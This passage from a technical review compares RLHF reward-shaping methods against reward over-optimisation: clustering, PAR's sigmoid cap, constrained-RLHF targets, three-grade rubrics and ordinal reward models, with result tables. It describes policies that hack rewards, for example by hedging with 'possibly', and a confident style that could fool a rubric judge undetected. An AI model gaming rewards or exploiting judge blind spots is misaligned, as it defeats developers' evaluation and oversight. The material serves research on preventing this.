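In one experiment, the researchers planted a preference for hedging by training reward models on a mix of comparisons. Either 80% or 90% of these rewarded following instructions correctly, and the rest rewarded words such as "possibly" and "maybe". Policies trained on the raw reward got better at following instructions and then got worse. At the 80% setting, they also hedged heavily. One policy began its answer to a riddle with "a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar" and repeated "possibly" throughout. Policies trained on clustered rewards hedged less and kept most of their gains in following instructions.

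Another baseline, clipping the most extreme 20% of scores, worked well when 10% of the comparisons rewarded hedging and disastrously when 20% did.

The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on ordinary prompts. Using the four public reward models, two KL coefficients and three test sets, they made 24 comparisons between raw and clustered rewards. They report that clustering significantly improved results in 10 comparisons and significantly worsened them in none. The table shows accuracy on MATH for three of the reward models, with the standard deviation over three runs. The policy scored 47.2% before this training.

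| Reward model | KL coefficient | Raw | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 0.01 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 |
| Skywork V1 | 0.05 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.01 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.05 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 0.01 | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 |
| GRM | 0.05 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |

With Skywork V2, clustering lowered average accuracy at both settings, by 18 points in one case. Neither drop counts as a regression because the one-standard-deviation ranges overlap. One result, 33.4 ± 28.3, is roughly what two normal runs and one near zero would produce. The researchers explain that in one run the policy answered the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question, and that the same failure occurred with raw rewards. Even if this is right, a method that ruined one run in three could pass this test, so "no regressions" means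 only that three runs per setting were too few to establish one.

Clustering helped most clearly with GRM at the weaker KL penalty, where it recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on the raw reward. Strengthening the KL penalty recovered even more.

### A cap on each response's reward

Clustering merges scores that are close together. Capping instead limits how much a very high score can earn. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a method called preference as reward (PAR), which compares each response's score r with the scores of M reference responses to the same prompt:

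reward = average of σ(r − r_ref) over the M references.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the sigmoid of the difference between a response's reward and a reference's reward is the probability that an annotator would prefer the response. This probability can't exceed 1, so increasing the response's lead from 2 to 8 raises it only from 0.88 to 0.9997.

The cap keeps the order of the scores but shrinks the gaps between the highest ones. Suppose a good response scores 2 above the reference and a false peak scores 8 above it. With β = 1, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of the false peak over the good response by 403 with the raw scores, but by only 1.13 with PAR. Best-of-n sampling would still choose the false peak, because the order is unchanged.

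Fu and colleagues chose this shape because they found that proxy scores became unreliable when they were high. The policy's actual win rate tracked PAR's preference probability up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4, and then dropped. Their second reason was that very large rewards are hard to predict. PPO trains another model, the critic, to predict rewards, and poor predictions make the policy's updates erratic. They also prove that the sigmoid minimises the variance of the updates, but only among rewards with the same average for each response, so the proof doesn't show that the sigmoid is the best shape.

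The table shows length-adjusted win rates against the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2.0 after PPO training of a 2-billion-parameter policy. The last column uses each policy's best checkpoint from training, as measured on a separate test set.

| Reward | After one pass through the data | Best version |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
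| WARM | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

PAR prevented the policy from collapsing when training continued too long, which gives the developer much more time to stop. When Fu and colleagues trained for two passes, PAR kept its win rate, while WARM and the rescaled reward did not. However, PAR did not produce a better policy than one trained on the unchanged reward and stopped at the right time.

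Clipping probably failed because its upper limit followed the running mean, which rose with the policy's scores. A fixed ceiling of 5 on the reward did reduce over-optimisation. PAR also needs a fixed point of comparison. It worked about as well with one reference response per prompt as with ten, but using the sigmoid of the raw score, with no reference, did much worse.

With GRPO, PAR's benefit nearly disappeared. Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking even with the unchanged reward, which PAR beat only slightly, late in training. A cap also helps less with GRPO, because GRPO rescales whatever gaps remain. Suppose that four responses beat their reference by 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 9.0, and that the last score is wrongly high.

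| Reward | Rewards before normalisation | GRPO advantage of the false peak |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 9.0 | 1.73 |
| PAR | 0.87, 0.88, 0.89, 1.00 | 1.71 |
| Clustering | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.73 |
| Pass above 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

Unlike the cap and the clustering, the pass/fail cutoff protects against a single falsely high score in a GRPO group, but the model then learns nothing from that group.

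### A target for the average reward

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, limit the policy's average reward instead of the reward for each response. They used several rule-based rewards, while *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to one learned reward model. The developer first trains policies without a KL penalty and plots their gold reward against proxy reward. The proxy score at which the gold reward peaks becomes the target, θ. The developer then trains a new policy to reach an average proxy reward of θ while changing as little as possible from the starting policy.

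Lagrangian relaxation, a standard technique for problems with constraints, turns the target into an adjustable weight μ:

maximise μ · (E[r] − θ) − KL(π ‖ π₀).

Training raises μ when the average reward is below the target θ and lowers it when the average is above θ. Dividing the expression by μ gives the ordinary KL-penalised objective with β = 1/μ, apart from a constant. For a single reward model, the method therefore amounts to finding the β at which the average reward meets the target.

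Like PAR, this method avoids the decline without raising the peak, but it requires gold scores to locate the peak, whereas PAR needs only reference responses. Because the target applies to the average score, a policy can meet it partly through a few extremely high scores, which PAR would cap.

### What a single cutoff hides

A pass-or-fail verdict already omits most of the detail that clustering and capping remove. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, argues that this discards evidence a developer needs. Cole models each verdict as the result of comparing an unreported score with a cutoff. If training moves every score proportionally towards or away from the cutoff, no score crosses it, so no verdict changes.

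For example, suppose answers pass a criterion if they score above 70, and a policy's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. Stretching the scores around 70 by a factor of 1.5 moves 60 to 55 and 90 to 100. The failing answers get worse and the passing ones get better, but the pass rate stays the same. Adding a middle grade for scores between 50 and 70 reveals the change.

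| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Not met | Partly met | Fully met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stretch | 60 | 10 | 15.9% | 68.3% | 15.9% |
| After the stretch | 55 | 15 | 36.9% | 47.2% | 15.9% |

The pass rate at a cutoff τ determines only (τ − mean)/(standard deviation). This gives one equation with two unknowns, so many combinations of mean and standard deviation fit it. The pass rate at a second cutoff gives another equation. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the distance between the cutoffs divided by the standard deviation. We can solve this for the standard deviation, then use either original equation to find the mean.

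The result extends to several criteria. The scores on each pass/fail criterion can be stretched by a different amount without changing the full record of which verdicts occur together, because stretching doesn't change the correlations between the criteria's scores. If the scores are jointly normal, adding a third grade to every criterion rules out all such stretches, and a fourth or fifth is unnecessary for this purpose. Any criterion left as pass/fail can still be stretched.

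Without the assumption of normality, scores can still move undetected within a grade, however many grades there are. A more serious problem arises when a policy learns a confident style that raises its score on every criterion in proportion to how strongly that criterion normally reflects general quality. Its scores then have the same distribution as those of a policy that really improved, so the two can't be told apart even from continuous scores. Cole constructed two policies of this kind whose predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points, although each combination of grades was as common in one as in the other. Detecting that difference requires outside evidence, such as correct answers or an independent judge.

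### How far the evidence goes

Cole tested the result on a 4-billion-parameter policy's answers to MATH and SciBench questions, graded by one judge on seven criteria. Stretching each criterion in turn on both datasets gave 14 cases, and in all of them the pass/fail verdicts stayed exactly the same while the three-grade verdicts changed. With a stretch of 1.5 and 1,024 answers, a statistical test detected the change at least 96.5% of the time. The test was given both distributions in advance, which a developer's monitor would not have.

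Cole applied these stretches artificially to fitted distributions and recorded scores, and they did not arise from training. Four searches through sampled answers found no natural case in which a harmful change left the distribution of verdicts exactly the same. Cole models ordinary improvement as one shared factor that moves all the criteria. This model fitted MATH and SciBench only roughly. On HealthBench it predicted the verdicts worse than assuming no change, perhaps because performance on medical tasks improves on separate criteria instead of all together.

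Cole recommends scoring each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1 and using those grades as the reward. The experiments support using the grades for monitoring, but they did not compare policies trained on two grades with policies trained on three.

### Dropping the middle grade

StepFun, an AI company, first used the scale that Cole recommends, then abandoned it. StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and writes long reports, which a judge marks against a rubric. The judge originally marked each criterion as fully, partially or not satisfied, for a reward of 1, 0.5 or 0. But strong AI judges agreed less with one another, and with human experts, on "partially satisfied" than on the other two grades.

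StepFun therefore merged the middle grade into one of its neighbours, depending on the type of criterion:

| Judge's mark | Reward for a desirable feature | Mark for an undesirable feature |
|---|---|---|
| Fully satisfied | 1 | 1 |
| Partially satisfied | 0 | 1 |
| Not satisfied | 0 | 0 |

Undesirable features have negative weights, so a mark of 1 lowers the total reward. A policy gets no credit for partly doing what the rubric asks, but it gets the full penalty for partly doing what the rubric forbids.

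Whether this reduces noise depends on which grades the judges confuse. If one judge marks a desirable feature "partially satisfied" and another marks it "not satisfied", their rewards used to differ by 0.5 and now agree. If the second judge instead marks it "fully satisfied", the difference grows from 0.5 to 1. StepFun's case for the change is based on overall agreement about the middle grade, which doesn't separate these two kinds of confusion, rather than on a comparison of policies trained with each scale.

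The merged scale also creates the blind spot that Cole describes, because a report that doesn't cite its sources at all earns the same reward as one that partly cites them. StepFun still used three grades for evaluation, in which the finished agent scored 61.42 on ResearchRubrics, a benchmark of expert-written criteria.

Cole's own data give some support to StepFun's worry. The theorem assumes that the cutoffs between grades stay fixed, but on both MATH and SciBench they drifted during training by more than sampling error can explain. The middle grade also made up only about 17% of marks, and 7% for the criterion where it was rarest, which left little data for locating its boundaries.

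### Grades in the training labels

Developers can also train the reward model on graded preferences, where the annotator picks the better of two responses and says whether it is slightly better, better or much better. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss does not use these grades and pushes the scores of any pair further apart, however slight the preference.

Some developers adjust the loss by hand. For Llama 2, for example, Meta tried requiring a larger lead for stronger preferences, with margins of 0 to 3 that it chose itself. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the boundaries from the data. If D is the gap between two responses' scores, and a preference level lies between the thresholds ζ₁ and ζ₂, its probability is

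σ(ζ₂ − D) − σ(ζ₁ − D).

Suppose "slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5. The probability of that label is then highest when the gap D is 1, so training stops widening the gap there. Training keeps widening the gap only for pairs at the strongest level, which has no upper threshold. The thresholds need a penalty on their size. Otherwise, once the model had sorted every training pair correctly, scaling up all the scores and thresholds by the same factor would keep lowering the loss.

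The researchers trained three language models as reward models on each of two datasets with seven preference levels, and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench. Their main version, which uses symmetric thresholds, had the highest overall score in 7 of the 12 comparisons. In the best case, it averaged 84.3% on RewardBench, compared with 80.2% for hand-chosen margins.

The ordinal model misranked 282 RewardBench pairs, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The wrong response's average lead fell proportionally more, from 3.8 to 0.5, and the largest leads fell from about 20 to under 2.5. Part of this drop may reflect a smaller overall scale, because the penalty on the thresholds also keeps the gaps between scores small. GRPO would cancel any change that only rescaled the scores. The tests measured reward models and not the policies trained on them, so it's unclear how much over-optimisation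 the method prevents.

Ordinal reward models differ from clustered ones, although Viswanathan and colleagues call the two structurally identical. An ordinal reward model gives each response a continuous score. Its thresholds apply to the gap between two responses' scores and are used only in training, so equally good responses can still get different scores afterwards.

### Where the results conflict

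Cole and StepFun disagree about the middle grade, but developers can resolve much of the disagreement by separating monitoring from training. The judge can record all three grades while the policy trains on only two. The records then show any shift from partly met to unmet, and inconsistent middle grades don't affect the reward. It is still unclear which reward trains a better policy. Tan and colleagues' PAPO used grades of 0, 0.5 and 1 for the reasoning in correct answers and outperformed a plain pass/fail reward, but it also changed the normalisation, so the middle grade may not explain the improvement.

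Afsharrad and colleagues' experiments suggest that unreliable grades do less harm as training labels than as rewards. When they shifted preference labels by one level, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when every label was shifted, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. The thresholds can adjust to a consistent shift across thousands of comparisons, but a judge's grade used directly as a reward affects the policy at once, without that adjustment.

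Viswanathan and colleagues argue for clustering because small differences between continuous scores are often meaningless, while Cole argues for a third grade because verdicts leave out differences the judge could have reported. A scale with a few reliable grades would address both problems. However, clustering doesn't provide the record Cole wants, because it ranks responses only against others to the same prompt, and those ranks stay the same if all the responses get worse together.

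Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking with GRPO and suggest that training stays stable because GRPO has no critic. Viswanathan and colleagues also used GRPO, but their policies learned to hedge, which made them worse at the task. So a policy can exploit a reward model's errors without a critic, although a critic can make over-optimisation worse.

The value of small differences also depends on what the score measures. Razin and colleagues showed that a policy learns slowly when its rewards barely vary, and clustering removes some of that variation. Viswanathan and colleagues answer that variation helps only when the responses differ in quality. In Ramasubramanian and colleagues' box-drawing task, the overlap was the goal, so every difference in score reflected a real difference in quality, and each cutoff discarded useful information. With the hedging reward, many of the differences came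 from a preference unrelated to the task, and merging scores helped.
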